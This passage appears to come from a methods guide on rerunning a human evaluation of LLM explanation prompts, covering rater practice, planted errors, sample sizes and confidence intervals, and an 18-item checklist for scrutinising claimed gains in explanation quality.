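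The analysts should practise before they start rating. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) required raters to match expert scores on at least 80% of practice items before they could begin. It also varied the order of the outputs systematically so that tiredness would affect every model equally. For the rerun, the practice scores should come from someone who has not worked on either prompt, or the analysts may learn the original team's preferences.

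Planted errors are worth adding because a clear layout can make an explanation more appealing without making it easier to check. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people the same reasoning in six formats. They put a single known error into each of 42 otherwise correct explanations. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at detecting and locating errors in plain chains of thought. The preferred formats also led to more false alarms.

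These were general reasoning problems, and security analysts may do better on network traffic. The rerun could test this by adding 20 outputs from each prompt, each with one figure changed, such as a packet rate ten times too high. Rating them would take each analyst about an extra hour.

With 80 records, the interval would extend about 0.13 points either side of the gain. If faithfulness again rose by 0.32, the interval would be 0.19 to 0.45, and the original result would look much more reliable. A rise of 0.10 would give an interval of −0.03 to 0.23, which would suggest that much of the original gain came from the layout, the weaker baseline or the raters' expectations, although the rerun could not separate their effects.

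Testing whether small models benefit more would take much more work. With the hand-written prompts, the original difference between Gemma's gain and ChatGPT's was 0.20 points, and detecting it reliably would take about 140 records for each model. The team would also need harder records if ChatGPT's explanations were already close to the top score.

### Questions for any such claim

Several of the questions below draw on existing templates. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina, 2021) is a form for recording how researchers ran a human evaluation, and *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) selects 20 questions of this kind to settle in advance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI model evaluations, covers grading instructions, agreement and uncertainty. For medical trials, *CONSORT 2025 expanded checklist* (Hopewell, Chan and Collins, 2025) includes items on how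 researchers achieved blinding and how similar the treatments looked.

1. What exactly did the baseline prompt ask for, and did its outputs contain reasons?
2. Did the researchers work as hard on the baseline as on the new prompt?
3. How did they choose the tasks and outputs, and how many outputs did the raters actually score?
4. Does the new prompt ask for anything that a criterion rewards and the baseline leaves out?
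5. What are the lowest and highest possible scores, and how many outputs received each score?
6. Do the raters work on this kind of problem, and did they help to write the prompts or the paper?
7. How did the researchers hide the prompt from the raters, and could the raters guess it anyway?
8. Do the outputs differ in length, layout or tone, and does the gain survive when these are matched?
9. Did each rater score the same mix of outputs, and what gain did each one find?
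10. How well did the raters agree on each criterion within each condition, before any discussion?
11. On tasks with known answers, did accuracy rise as well, or did wrong answers also get higher ratings?
12. Did anyone check the facts and steps in the outputs without relying on the raters' impressions?
13. What were the two means, and how wide is the interval around the difference?
14. How many comparisons lie behind an "up to" figure, and which one did the researchers name in advance?
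15. Does the order of the models change when the gain is in points, or as a share of the gap closed?
16. Are the printed averages possible for the stated sample size?
17. Did the researchers report results for every criterion they described?
18. Can readers see the prompts, the outputs and each rater's scores?
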